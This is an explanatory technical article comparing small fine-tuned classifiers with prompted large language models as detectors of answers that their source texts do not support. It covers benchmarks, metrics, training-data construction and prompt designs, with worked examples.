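# Small fine-tuned classifiers and large prompted language models as hallucination detectors

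## What is hallucination detection, and what are the two ways to do it?

Hallucination detection is the task of deciding whether a source text supports an answer written by a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible text, which can be wrong. The usual remedy is to give the model a source to work from, such as a document to summarise, a business record to describe, or passages found by a search for the user's question. Using passages from a search is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG reduces errors, but models still add details that appear nowhere in the passages and garble details that do. A detector compares the finished answer with the source text and reports whether the source supports it.

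*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. A user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to one retrieved passage, 3D ultrasounds are done between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Human annotators marked that phrase as a conflict with the source. Both numbers appear in the passage, but as the range for 3D ultrasounds in general, so a program that only looked for numbers absent from the source would miss the error.

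### Supported is not the same as true

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes failures of faithfulness, which is agreement with the source provided, from failures of factuality, which is agreement with the world. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so the answer "water is odorless" is unfaithful but true. An answer can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in its source. From here on, "hallucination" means content that the source text does not support, whether or not it is true.

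Some people will find this rule too strict. Niu and colleagues' annotators had to mark as a hallucination the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards if the restaurant's record did not mention cards, even though most restaurants take them. The rule was chosen because models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and because operators of RAG systems usually tell the model not to state facts without support. The annotators also put a separate tag on additions that may well be true, so that other researchers can count them differently.

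*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms by splitting an answer into claims and using a reference text, R. The answer is unfaithful if it contains a claim c that R does not support (R ⊭ c). It is factually incorrect if it contains a claim that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c), or one that is specific enough to check and is false. The definitions agree on a correct answer with no added detail, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that R lacks.

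That one case can greatly distort a detector's measured accuracy. The same researchers labelled 900 answers by hand for factual correctness, then had several large models label them with a prompt about faithfulness. On the 300 answers from one small model, Mistral-7B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 answers that the human annotator had accepted and missed none that the annotator had rejected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with the same prompt, flagged 28 accepted answers and missed 18 rejected ones. The references were short, so many of GPT-5.4's 144 "errors" were probably correct judgements of faithfulness. Readers therefore need to know which definition the labels follow to interpret a detector's score.

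### Encoders, generators, fine-tuning and prompting

Both ways of building a detector start with a pre-trained model. In pre-training, a neural network is trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, typically to fill in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) or to predict the next token. Each round of training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. No one has to label the text, and the network learns a good deal of grammar, word meaning and general knowledge from it.

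An encoder is a pre-trained model that reads a whole text at once and interprets each token using the words both before and after it. BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT are the most common encoders in this field. An encoder outputs a list of numbers representing each token in its context, but does not write sentences. To get a verdict, developers add a thin layer called a classification head, which converts those numbers into the probability of a label.

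GPT and Claude are generators, which produce text from left to right, one token at a time. A generator therefore gives its verdict as text, which can be a bare "yes" or "no" or several paragraphs of reasoning that end in a conclusion.

*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on checking claims against documents, distinguishes two main approaches. The first is to fine-tune a specialised checker. Developers collect examples of source texts and claims with the correct label for each, then continue training a pre-trained model on them, changing its parameters until its outputs match the labels. The second is to prompt a large general-purpose model, which leaves its parameters unchanged. The prompt contains the source, the claim and an instruction asking whether the source supports the claim. A model used this way is called a prompted judge. The prompt is few-shot if it also includes a handful of worked examples,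 and zero-shot if it doesn't.

Much of the fine-tuning approach grew out of an older task, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. Suppose the premise is the ultrasound passage. "The best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30" follows from it (entailment). "The best pictures come after week 35" contradicts it (contradiction). "The scan takes half an hour" may be true or false given the passage (neutral). Hallucination detection needs only two labels, so *MiniCheck* merges contradiction and neutral into "unsupported". NLI models are also a convenient starting point for further training. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) started with a DeBERTa encoder already trained on NLI and fine-tuned it on answers from RAG systems.

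"Small" covers a wide range of sizes. The detectors in *TinyLettuce* (2025) have 17 to 68 million parameters and run on an ordinary processor. Belyi and colleagues use 440 million, and the models in *MiniCheck* have 355 million or 770 million. *TinyLettuce* compares its detectors with general models including Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, nearly 14,000 times as many as the smallest detector.

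"Small", "fine-tuned" and "encoder" describe different properties of a detector, and a model can have one without the others. The best model in *MiniCheck* is Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder, in which one half reads the input and the other half writes the output. *Lynx* (2024) describes two detectors of 8 and 70 billion parameters, both generators fine-tuned to write out their reasoning before a verdict of pass or fail. KRLabsOrg offers a 2-billion-parameter generator that lists the unsupported phrases of an answer word for word. *LettucePrevent* has only 68 million parameters but is not an encoder. It reads left to right, so it can check an answer while another model is still writing it. When a small fine-tuned encoder beats or loses to a prompted GPT-4, the two models therefore differ in at least three ways, and we can't tell from the score alone which of them mattered.

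### What gets a label

A detector can judge a whole answer, a single claim or a single word. A judgment on the whole answer is the simplest to use, since an operator can either block the answer or let it pass, but the reader still has to find the error.

*MiniCheck* checks claims one sentence at a time and counts a sentence as supported if at least one of the available documents supports it. A sentence can contain several facts, only some of which are supported. In one of the paper's examples, a summary of a broadcast interview says that some airlines call weather and labour problems uncontrollable and that experts disagree. The sentence breaks into four facts, and the source supports three. The expert in the interview conceded the point about weather and disputed only the one about labour, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported. Checking each fact separately would show which one is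 unsupported, but it takes many more checks. The paper cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each. With five documents to consult for each fact, one biography needs 130 to 205 checks.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task at the finest level, where a detector gives each token of the answer a score between 0 and 1. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses a ModernBERT encoder, which reads the source text, question and answer as one sequence and gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated. The program then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted phrase. Token scores can also be combined into a score for the whole answer. Belyi and colleagues take the support probability of the least supported token, p = min(p₁, …, pᵣ), and set the answer's hallucination probability to 1 − p. If one token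 has a support probability of 0.12 and all the others are above 0.9, the answer's hallucination probability is 0.88.

Scores from different levels are not comparable. Niu and colleagues tested a prompted GPT-4-turbo on two tasks using the same answers. Its F1 (a combined score, explained below) was 63.4% for saying whether an answer contained a hallucination, but 28.3% for marking the hallucinated characters. People also find the finer task harder. Pairs of annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but on 78.8% of marked phrases.

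Most of these verdicts depend on a threshold that someone chooses, above which the detector's score counts as an alarm. *MiniCheck* sets the threshold at 0.5 for most detectors, because the goal was a system that works on new material without adjustment. It reports that small changes to the threshold hardly matter, since most detectors give scores close to 0 or 1. Belyi and colleagues instead tuned the threshold of their own detector, and those of several rivals, for the best overall F1. A prompted judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to tune, which can put it at a disadvantage in a comparison with tuned detectors.

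### Reading the scores

Suppose two hypothetical detectors check the same 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain a hallucination and 800 do not. Detector A is fairly selective, while Detector B flags nearly everything.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated and flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 196 |
| Hallucinated but passed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 4 |
| Supported but flagged (false positives, FP) | 40 | 700 |
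| Supported and passed (true negatives, TN) | 760 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Macro F1 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, TP / (TP + FP). For B that is 196 out of 896. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN), and B's is very high. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages this score with the F1 for detecting supported answers. Balanced accuracy, ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)], averages recall and the share of supported answers that the detector passes. A detector that ignores its input scores 0.5 on average, so B's 0.55 is barely better than guessing.

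B is a caricature, but not by much. The prompted GPT-4-turbo in the test by Niu and colleagues caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers with a precision of 46.9%, hence the F1 of 63.4%. On the question-answering part its precision was 33.2%, so two alarms in three were false. (The paper prints an F1 of 45.6% for that part, though its own precision and recall of 90.6% imply 48.6%.)

F1 also has a weakness, because it changes with the proportion of hallucinations in the test set. Belyi and colleagues found hallucinations in 22% of the customer-support answers they collected but only 6% of the legal ones. Suppose detector A is tested on a set where 60 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. If it still catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers, it catches 48 of the 60 and wrongly flags 47 of the other 940. Its precision drops to 0.51 and its F1 to 0.62, while its balanced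 accuracy doesn't change.

F1 can make a useless detector look good on a test set split evenly between hallucinated and correct outputs, where flagging everything earns 0.67. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity, as a detector of bad summaries. It had a recall of 0.991, a precision of 0.492 and an F1 of 0.658, the highest F1 of the five methods compared on that task. Its AUROC was 0.469, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

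AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A high AUROC shows that a detector ranks answers well, but an operator still has to find a threshold that works. If a judge gives only yes or no, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, provided ties count as half.

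### The test sets that recur

Five collections of labelled examples supply most of the published comparisons.

- LLM-AggreFact, assembled for *MiniCheck*, combines ten human-labelled datasets into about 13,000 test claims, each with a document to check it against, from news, dialogue, science and healthcare.
- RAGTruth, from Niu and colleagues, holds 17,790 answers by six language models to question-answering, summarising and data-description tasks, with every hallucinated phrase marked by hand; 43.1% of the answers contain at least one.
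- HaluEval, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, has 30,000 examples for which ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer on purpose (U.S. Highway 70 in place of 60, for instance), plus 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels.
- FaithBench, from Bao and colleagues, consists of 660 summaries by ten models, drawn mainly from cases on which popular detectors disagreed, so scores on it are low by design.
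- HaluBench, released with *Lynx*, contains 15,000 questions with a context and an answer, some of them from finance and medicine; GPT-4o made many of the hallucinated answers by slightly altering correct ones, and a wrong answer that agrees with its context counts as supported.

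## How does a small model learn to detect unsupported text?

A pre-trained encoder with a new classification head gives arbitrary verdicts at first, because the head usually starts with random parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make its verdicts more accurate. The training program feeds the model a source text and a claim with a known label, and the model outputs a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures the error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and rises to 1.61 when p is 0.2. The program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. It repeats this process with the next examples.

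This procedure doesn't force the model to compare what the claim says with what the source says. If most unsupported claims in the training set mention names that the source lacks, the model can reach a low loss by checking only for missing names. It will then accept a claim that uses names from the source but misstates how they are related. Much of the work on small detectors therefore goes into building training examples on which such shortcuts fail.

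### One label for a source and a claim

The simplest design joins the source and the claim into one input. The encoder updates each token's representation, a list of numbers, using information from the other tokens, so the representation of a date in the claim comes to reflect the dates in the source. The classification head then converts a single representation of the whole input into the probability that the claim is supported. Flan-T5 generates text, so it doesn't need such a head. Developers can instead calculate the probability from the scores it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

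NLI models already take this kind of input, but they do badly on whole documents. NLI examples rarely resemble a sentence from a summary, which may combine several facts from different parts of an article. A comparison in *MiniCheck* isolates the effect of the training data. Flan-T5-large had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% on LLM-AggreFact when fine-tuned on all 163,000 examples of ANLI, which people wrote to fool existing NLI models. It reached 74.7% when fine-tuned instead on 35,000 examples, including 14,000 new ones designed for checking claims against documents.

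AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, was trained on a wide range of tasks instead. It is a RoBERTa encoder with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4.7 million examples. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that the examples came from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase and summarisation. The developers converted each example into a context, a claim and a label. The label is binary for some examples, one of the three NLI classes for others, and a number between 0 and 1 for the rest.

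To check a long text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages these. Suppose a source has three chunks and an answer has two sentences. The first sentence scores 0.10, 0.95 and 0.20, so it keeps 0.95. The second scores 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so it keeps 0.15. The answer's score is 0.55, which looks acceptable even though nothing supports the second sentence. In a longer answer, a single unsupported sentence lowers the average even less. This problem doesn't arise when the detector judges one sentence at a time, as in LLM-AggreFact. Splitting the source can also cause errors when half the evidence for a sentence is in one chunk and half in another. Neither chunk supports the sentence on its own, so even the higher of the two scores is low.

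### Examples that differ by one sentence

MiniCheck uses language models to write training examples in which a claim contains several facts and each fact depends on several sentences of the source. Human labels for real errors are slow to collect, and most existing datasets are meant only for testing. The first of its methods starts with a claim and builds documents around it.

For the made-up claim "The library opened in 1998 and holds 40,000 books," GPT-3.5 extracts two atomic facts, the opening year and the number of books. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the year, these could be "The library opened in the same year as the swimming pool" and "The swimming pool opened in 1998." For the books, they could be "The library has four floors" and "Each floor of the library holds 10,000 books." GPT-4 then writes a document that supports the claim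 by including the content of all four sentences, with an instruction not to state the two facts themselves.

To make an unsupported case, GPT-4 rewrites the document from only three of the sentences. Without the pool's opening date, a reader can't work out when the library opened. GPT-4 then judges whether the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts still imply the affected fact, and the developers discard the example if they do. The developers also pair the documents with parts of the claim as well as the whole claim.

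| Document | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The library opened in 1998 and holds 40,000 books | Supported |
| Pool's opening date left out | The library opened in 1998 and holds 40,000 books | Unsupported |
| Pool's opening date left out | The library opened in 1998 | Unsupported |
| Pool's opening date left out | The library holds 40,000 books | Supported |

Two facts allow three versions of the claim, and removing one sentence at a time gives four shortened documents in addition to the complete one. One original claim can therefore produce up to 15 examples, seven supported and eight unsupported.

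Documents that GPT-4 writes don't look much like the ones a detector will check in practice, so the second method starts with a real document. It cuts the document into three chunks and has GPT-4 summarise each in one sentence. The developers assume that these summaries are correct, because models rarely make mistakes when summarising such short passages. They split each summary into atomic facts, delete one sentence of the chunk at a time, and have a language model decide after each deletion which facts the chunk still supports. They also test each summary against the other two chunks. These examples are harder because documents often repeat information in different words, so another chunk may support part of the summary indirectly.

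Together the two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The documents are short, averaging 189 words for the first method and 164 for the second. The developers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, choosing those that earlier models had got wrong, and found that using more of ANLI didn't help. They also added their own 14,000 examples to AlignScore's training data, an increase of only 0.3%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7%.

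Near-identical cases with opposite labels are useful because they rule out shortcuts. The claim about the library appears with both labels, so the model can't predict the label from the claim's wording alone. Counting shared words doesn't help much either, because the two documents share a topic and nearly all their vocabulary. The cases differ in whether the document contains the missing link. Each source-claim pair can also be pictured as a point, with a decision boundary between the points the model accepts and those it rejects. A library claim paired with an article about football lies far from any supported case, so almost any boundary between them classifies both correctly. When two points with opposite labels are close together, the boundary has very little room to pass between them.

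Trained detectors only partly learn to check whether a source contains all the evidence a claim needs. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) took supported claims from Wikipedia whose evidence consists of at least two sentences and deleted a necessary sentence from the source. A detector that uses the evidence should accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. Of the claims each model first accepted, the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck rejected only 34% after the deletion, and AlignScore rejected 18%. The remaining text was apparently similar enough to the other claims for the models to keep accepting them.

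MiniCheck also outputs only a number, with no explanation, which its developers list as a limitation. If a sentence gets a support probability of 0.08, the operator can't tell which fact is unsupported or which part of the source contradicts it. Checking each atomic fact separately helps locate the error, but it takes two to four times as many checks and lowered the Flan-T5 version's balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%.

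### Longer chains of evidence

Lei and colleagues suspected that MiniCheck's training claims were too easy. They used GPT-4o to turn each document into a graph that links entities, such as people, places and dates, by the relations stated in the text. They then counted how many connected relations a reader has to check to verify each supported claim. They left out unsupported claims because an invented claim may have no counterpart in the graph. Among the MiniCheck claims made from real documents, 71% needed only one relation and 6% needed three or more. In RAGTruth, which contains answers that models wrote without being told to make errors, the share needing three or more was 16% for question answering, 21% for summaries and 25% for descriptions of business records.

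Lei and colleagues trained their detector, FactCG, on MiniCheck's training set plus harder examples. Suppose a document states that Lin designed a museum, that Lin comes from Porto, and that Porto lies on the Douro. A program picks out this chain of three relations. A language model then writes a claim that covers every entity in the chain, such as "Lin, who designed the museum, comes from Porto, a city on the Douro." To make the claim unsupported, the language model removes one randomly chosen relation from the document. Lei and colleagues made 2,068 examples this way from the same documents as MiniCheck, using only chains of three or four relations.

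Another 14,646 examples came from HotpotQA and Musique, two public sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence to answer. A language model rewrote each question and its answer as a statement. HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, so the researchers could remove a relation from those sentences. Musique already includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text, and those questions supplied the unsupported cases.

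A more basic change is how the examples get their labels. A language model labels many of MiniCheck's examples, so its mistakes enter the training data. FactCG labels each example by how it was built, so an intact document counts as supporting the claim and a document with a relation removed counts as not supporting it. Lei and colleagues argue that this lets the small model surpass the large one that helped make its data. I think the argument is sound but incomplete, because a language model still deletes the relation. If the document states the relation twice and the model removes only one mention, the label is wrong.

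Training on both kinds of new example helped each of the three networks that Lei and colleagues tried. Without these examples, average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact fell by 1.3 points for Flan-T5, 1.9 for RoBERTa and 3.1 for DeBERTa. The researchers ran each experiment once and tuned a separate threshold for every dataset, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

In the deletion test, FactCG's RoBERTa version was stricter than MiniCheck but got no more pairs right. It changed its verdict on 54% of the claims it had first accepted, against MiniCheck's 34%, but both detectors got 24.4% of pairs entirely right. These figures imply that FactCG accepted only 45% of the intact cases, while MiniCheck accepted 71%. The DeBERTa version did improve, from 26.5% to 33.9% of pairs, while accepting slightly more of the intact cases.

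FactCG also splits the source into chunks, as AlignScore does. The chunks are 400 or 550 tokens long, and FactCG uses the highest score from any chunk. It was trained on chains of three and four relations, but it can connect the relations in a chain only if they are all in the same chunk.

### A label for every token

Luna, the detector from Belyi and colleagues, applies a classification head to every token of the answer. The developers started from a natural language inference (NLI) model and copied its head as the starting point for Luna's, with one output for each NLI label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Training raises the entailment probability of supported tokens. For hallucinated tokens, it lowers the entailment probability and raises the contradiction probability. In use, Luna treats a token's entailment probability as the probability that the token is supported.

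Labelling tokens also makes it possible to handle a long source by splitting it into windows. An encoder of this type compares every token with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. Belyi and colleagues found that windows of 512 tokens made the best use of their hardware. Each window contains the whole question, the whole answer and as much of the source as fits. If the question and answer take up 140 tokens, 372 are left for the source, and a source of 4,000 tokens needs 11 windows.

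The detector combines the windows by taking the highest support probability that each answer token j has in any of them, pⱼ = max(p₁ⱼ, p₂ⱼ, …). The answer's hallucination probability is 1 minus the lowest pⱼ. For example, an answer might state that Washington is the US capital and dates from 1791. The first window of the source describes the city as the capital, and the second gives the year of its founding. This example uses just three of the answer's tokens, with invented probabilities.

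| | "Washington" | "capital" | "1791" | Lowest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Window 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Highest in the column | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The hallucination probability is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06, so the answer passes. A detector that scored the whole answer against each window would give low support scores, 0.08 and 0.10, because each window leaves part of the answer unsupported. Averaging them gives a hallucination probability of 0.91, which is a false alarm, and using the higher score still gives 0.90. If the answer had the wrong year, no window would support that token, so its highest probability would stay low and the first detector would correctly flag the answer.

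Belyi and colleagues compared Luna with a version that judges whole answers, using legal contracts of different lengths. Luna performed 13% worse on sources of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than on sources under 5,000 tokens, and 32% worse on longer ones. The whole-answer version performed 21% and 44% worse. As expected, Luna's performance fell less in both longer groups, though the longest group had only 78 examples. Luna still can't combine evidence across windows to support a single token. If one window says the capital is named after the first president, and another says the first president was George Washington, neither window alone supports the claim that the capital is named after George Washington.

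The window method needs labels that record where the support is, because a token can have support in one window and none in the next. GPT-4-turbo labelled about 75,000 training examples by listing the source sentences that support each sentence of an answer. Remarks such as "the documents do not give a date" are acceptable although no particular source sentence supports them, so they had a separate category and counted as supported in every window. When GPT-4-turbo's label for the whole answer conflicted with its labels for the sentences, the developers had it label the example again, up to three times. They treated every token of a partly supported sentence as unsupported. Luna makes a prediction for each token but learned from these sentence-level labels, so it may highlight much of a sentence in which only one word is wrong.

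*LettuceDetect* has the same basic design but was trained on RAGTruth, where people had marked the specific phrases that were hallucinated. The input is a start marker followed by the source, the question and the answer, with separators between them. Each answer token has the label 0 for supported or 1 for hallucinated. The source and question tokens are masked, which means they have a special label that excludes them from the loss. The encoder still reads them, but the loss measures only its errors on the answer tokens.

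In one RAGTruth example, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, according to a retrieved passage, but the answer contains "the highest 75%". Both "highest" and "75%" appear in the passage, so the detector has to learn to represent "highest 75%" in the answer in a way that reflects which percentage the passage pairs with "highest".

LettuceDetect reads each source whole instead of dividing it into windows. Its encoder, ModernBERT, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and the developers set a limit of 4,096 for training, enough for the longest RAGTruth example, which has 2,632. Within that limit, a token can draw on evidence from anywhere in the source. The developers skipped the NLI training that Luna and other earlier encoders had used, and trained for six passes through the data on a single GPU. LettuceDetect scored well above Luna on RAGTruth, but only LettuceDetect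 had trained on RAGTruth, and the two use different encoders. The result shows that a detector can perform well without NLI training, but not whether NLI training would have improved LettuceDetect.

LettuceDetect can highlight more text than the error itself. In an example on its project page, France's population is 67 million in the source and 69 million in the answer, and the detector highlights the whole sentence about the population.

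An encoder trained on complete answers is less suited to unfinished ones. *LettucePrevent* reads from left to right, so one pass over a finished answer trains it on every partial version. In a test that simulated checking during writing, both models had low F1 scores for hallucinations, with 0.39 for *LettucePrevent* and 0.36 for the smaller LettuceDetect model.

### Putting errors into correct answers

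RAGTruth took people a long time to label, and a developer working with a new kind of document may not have a comparable dataset. *TinyLettuce* keeps LettuceDetect's token labels but generates much of the training data automatically. A program gives a language model a source and a correct answer, and prompts it to rewrite the answer with an error of a chosen type and intensity, such as a wrong number or date. The released detectors were trained on 3,000 examples generated from a biomedical question set, half of them with errors. Some versions were trained on these alone, for use in one domain, and others on RAGTruth as well.

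The other change is the encoder. TinyLettuce uses the smallest models in the Ettin family. Hugging Face's *Ettin Suite* (2025) describes the family as following ModernBERT's training recipe. In the project's demonstration, a source gives 2,400 mg as the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, and the 17-million-parameter detector highlights "3200mg" in the answer.

Inserting errors into answers takes little effort, but it lacks a safeguard that MiniCheck has. MiniCheck changes the source and leaves the claim alone, so the same claim appears as both supported and unsupported. Inserting errors changes the answer instead. If the language model's insertions have a recognisable style, the detector can learn that style and ignore the source. It would then do well on other inserted errors but worse on the mistakes that models make by themselves.

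In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) took several precautions against this when they built LettuceDetect's successor. Their language model returns only a short piece of the original answer and a replacement for it. An ordinary program then makes the substitution, which also gives the exact position of the error. In the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, only the invented name `set_active_device` gets the hallucination label. The program rejects an edit if it covers too much of the answer, contains a giveaway word such as "incorrect", or introduces a supposedly invented name that already occurs in the source. About half of the attempted edits to code passed these checks.

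For the code examples, the researchers also added missing function definitions and documentation for outside software libraries to the source text. Without these, a correct answer might call a function from an omitted file, and a detector could not tell it from an invented one. In total, they made 74,285 new examples from code, the output of programming tools, scientific papers, software documentation and Wikipedia. They reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set, tightened 235 highlighted phrases and removed 23 examples. The training examples had only the automatic checks, so they probably contain similar flaws.

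Kovács and colleagues used this material, RAGTruth and a multilingual set to train an encoder with 307 million parameters, which labels tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter generator mentioned earlier. The generator marks unsupported phrases and also names the type of each, such as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a reference to something that doesn't exist. The type doesn't fully explain the error, but it tells the reader more than a highlight does. The generator had the higher F1 for marking phrases, 0.69 against 0.64 overall and 0.60 against 0.51 on code. But it was also more than six times as large and could take inputs four times as long, so the result doesn't show that generating text is the better method. An 8-billion-parameter generator did no better than the encoder on code.

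### Pulling faithful answers towards the source

Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, changed the loss function rather than the examples. An encoder can represent a whole text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts about similar things tend to have similar embeddings. A faithful and a hallucinated description of the same restaurant can therefore have similar embeddings, which makes them hard to tell apart. Yamada and Arase measured the distances from source texts to faithful and hallucinated answers, using a RoBERTa encoder before fine-tuning, and found that the two distributions were nearly the same.

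Their method trains on triples of a source, a faithful answer and a hallucinated answer. RAGTruth suits this well because six models answered each prompt, and often some of them hallucinated while others did not. Leaving out the prompts where all six answers had the same label, Yamada and Arase obtained 15,660 triples. For each one they calculate

loss = max(0, α + d(source, faithful) − d(source, hallucinated)),

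where d is the cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 1 for embeddings at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The margin α, which they set to 1 for RoBERTa, is how much further away the hallucinated answer has to be. Suppose the faithful answer is at a distance of 0.3 and the hallucinated one at 0.5. The loss is 1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and training moves the first closer and the second away. Once they reach 0.1 and 1.2, the sum is negative, the loss is 0, and this triple has no further effect.

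Yamada and Arase also train a classification head on the embeddings of the source and one answer, adding its cross-entropy to the triplet loss. After training, they use only the classifier, not the distances, to judge a new answer, so that answer doesn't need a faithful or hallucinated counterpart for comparison.

After training, the two distributions of distances had clearly separate peaks, but the effect on detection was smaller. With a RoBERTa encoder of 125 million parameters, F1 on RAGTruth rose from 66.8% for the classifier alone to 69.5% with the triplet loss. Recall rose from 58.2% to 83.1%, but precision fell from 78.3% to 59.8%, so much of the change came from flagging more answers. Lowering the plain classifier's threshold would also have raised its recall, and Yamada and Arase do not report an AUROC, which would help distinguish better detection from a change in threshold. In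 the same experiment with Phi-3.5, a generator with 3.8 billion parameters, the triplet loss made almost no difference, with an F1 of 68.6% against 68.5%.

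## How does a prompted language model judge support, and how much does the prompt matter?

A developer who prompts a model can change only the input text and how a program turns the output into a verdict. These choices can matter as much as the choice of model. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried seven prompts on the same 402 answers, and GPT-4o's macro F1 ranged from 47% to 70%.

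### From a bare yes to a structured verdict

The simplest design is to ask the model directly whether the source supports the text. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave ChatGPT an article and a summary and asked whether the two were consistent, which they defined as "all information in the summary is supported by the article". One version of the prompt asked for an immediate yes or no, and the other asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. The order matters because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, so its reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

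Even this design needs rules for interpreting the output. ChatGPT sometimes rated a summary "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent", and Luo and colleagues counted both as inconsistent. They also found that ChatGPT tended to rate summaries as consistent when they shared many words with the article, even if the article didn't support them, an error that small detectors also make.

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into two prompts. With the first, the model breaks each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. With the second, it receives the source and all the statements, and gives a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the source supports each one. The score is F = |V| / |S|, the number of supported statements divided by the total, so an answer with ten supported statements out of twelve scores 0.83. As with AlignScore's average, one serious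 error in a long answer barely lowers the score.

Es and colleagues tested the method on pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Its choice matched the human annotators' in 95% of pairs, compared with 72% when ChatGPT just scored each answer from 0 to 10. This was an easy test, since ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page. The 0–10 scale also produced ties, which the researchers broke at random.

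Jacovi and colleagues' most elaborate prompts ask for a structured verdict in a single call. For each sentence of the answer, the judge writes a JSON record containing the sentence, a label, a short reason and, where one exists, an excerpt from the source. The four labels are supported, unsupported, contradictory, and one for sentences that need no support, such as a greeting. In the strictest version, the excerpt must fully entail the sentence, and anything without indisputable evidence counts as unsupported. The whole answer counts as inaccurate if any sentence is unsupported or contradictory.

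A developer can also use the model's token probabilities instead of its written answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the prompt shows a proposed answer and asks whether it is true or false, and the score, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "True". The paper had models assess their own answers, but a developer can add a source text and ask whether it supports the answer. The score is continuous, so the developer can set a threshold and compute an AUROC. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, so a score of 0.55 didn't mean a 55% chance of being right. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not provide, as Es and colleagues noted in 2023.

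Suppose a source has 2,000 tokens and a 200-token answer contains twelve claims. The table gives rough token counts, which exclude the instructions and assume explanations of typical length.

| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2,200 | 1 |
| Probability of "True" | 1 | 2,200 | 1 |
| Reasoning, then a verdict | 1 | 2,200 | 300 |
| Structured verdict on each sentence | 1 | 2,200 | 700 |
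| Ragas, all claims checked together | 2 | 2,450 | 650 |
| Claims checked one at a time | 13 | 24,450 | 260 |

Written tokens usually cost more than read ones. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the list price of OpenAI's gpt-6-sol as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the structured verdict costs about 2.6 times as much as a bare yes or no. Checking the claims one at a time costs nearly 12 times as much as a bare yes or no, mostly because the model rereads the source for each claim.

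### One model, several prompts

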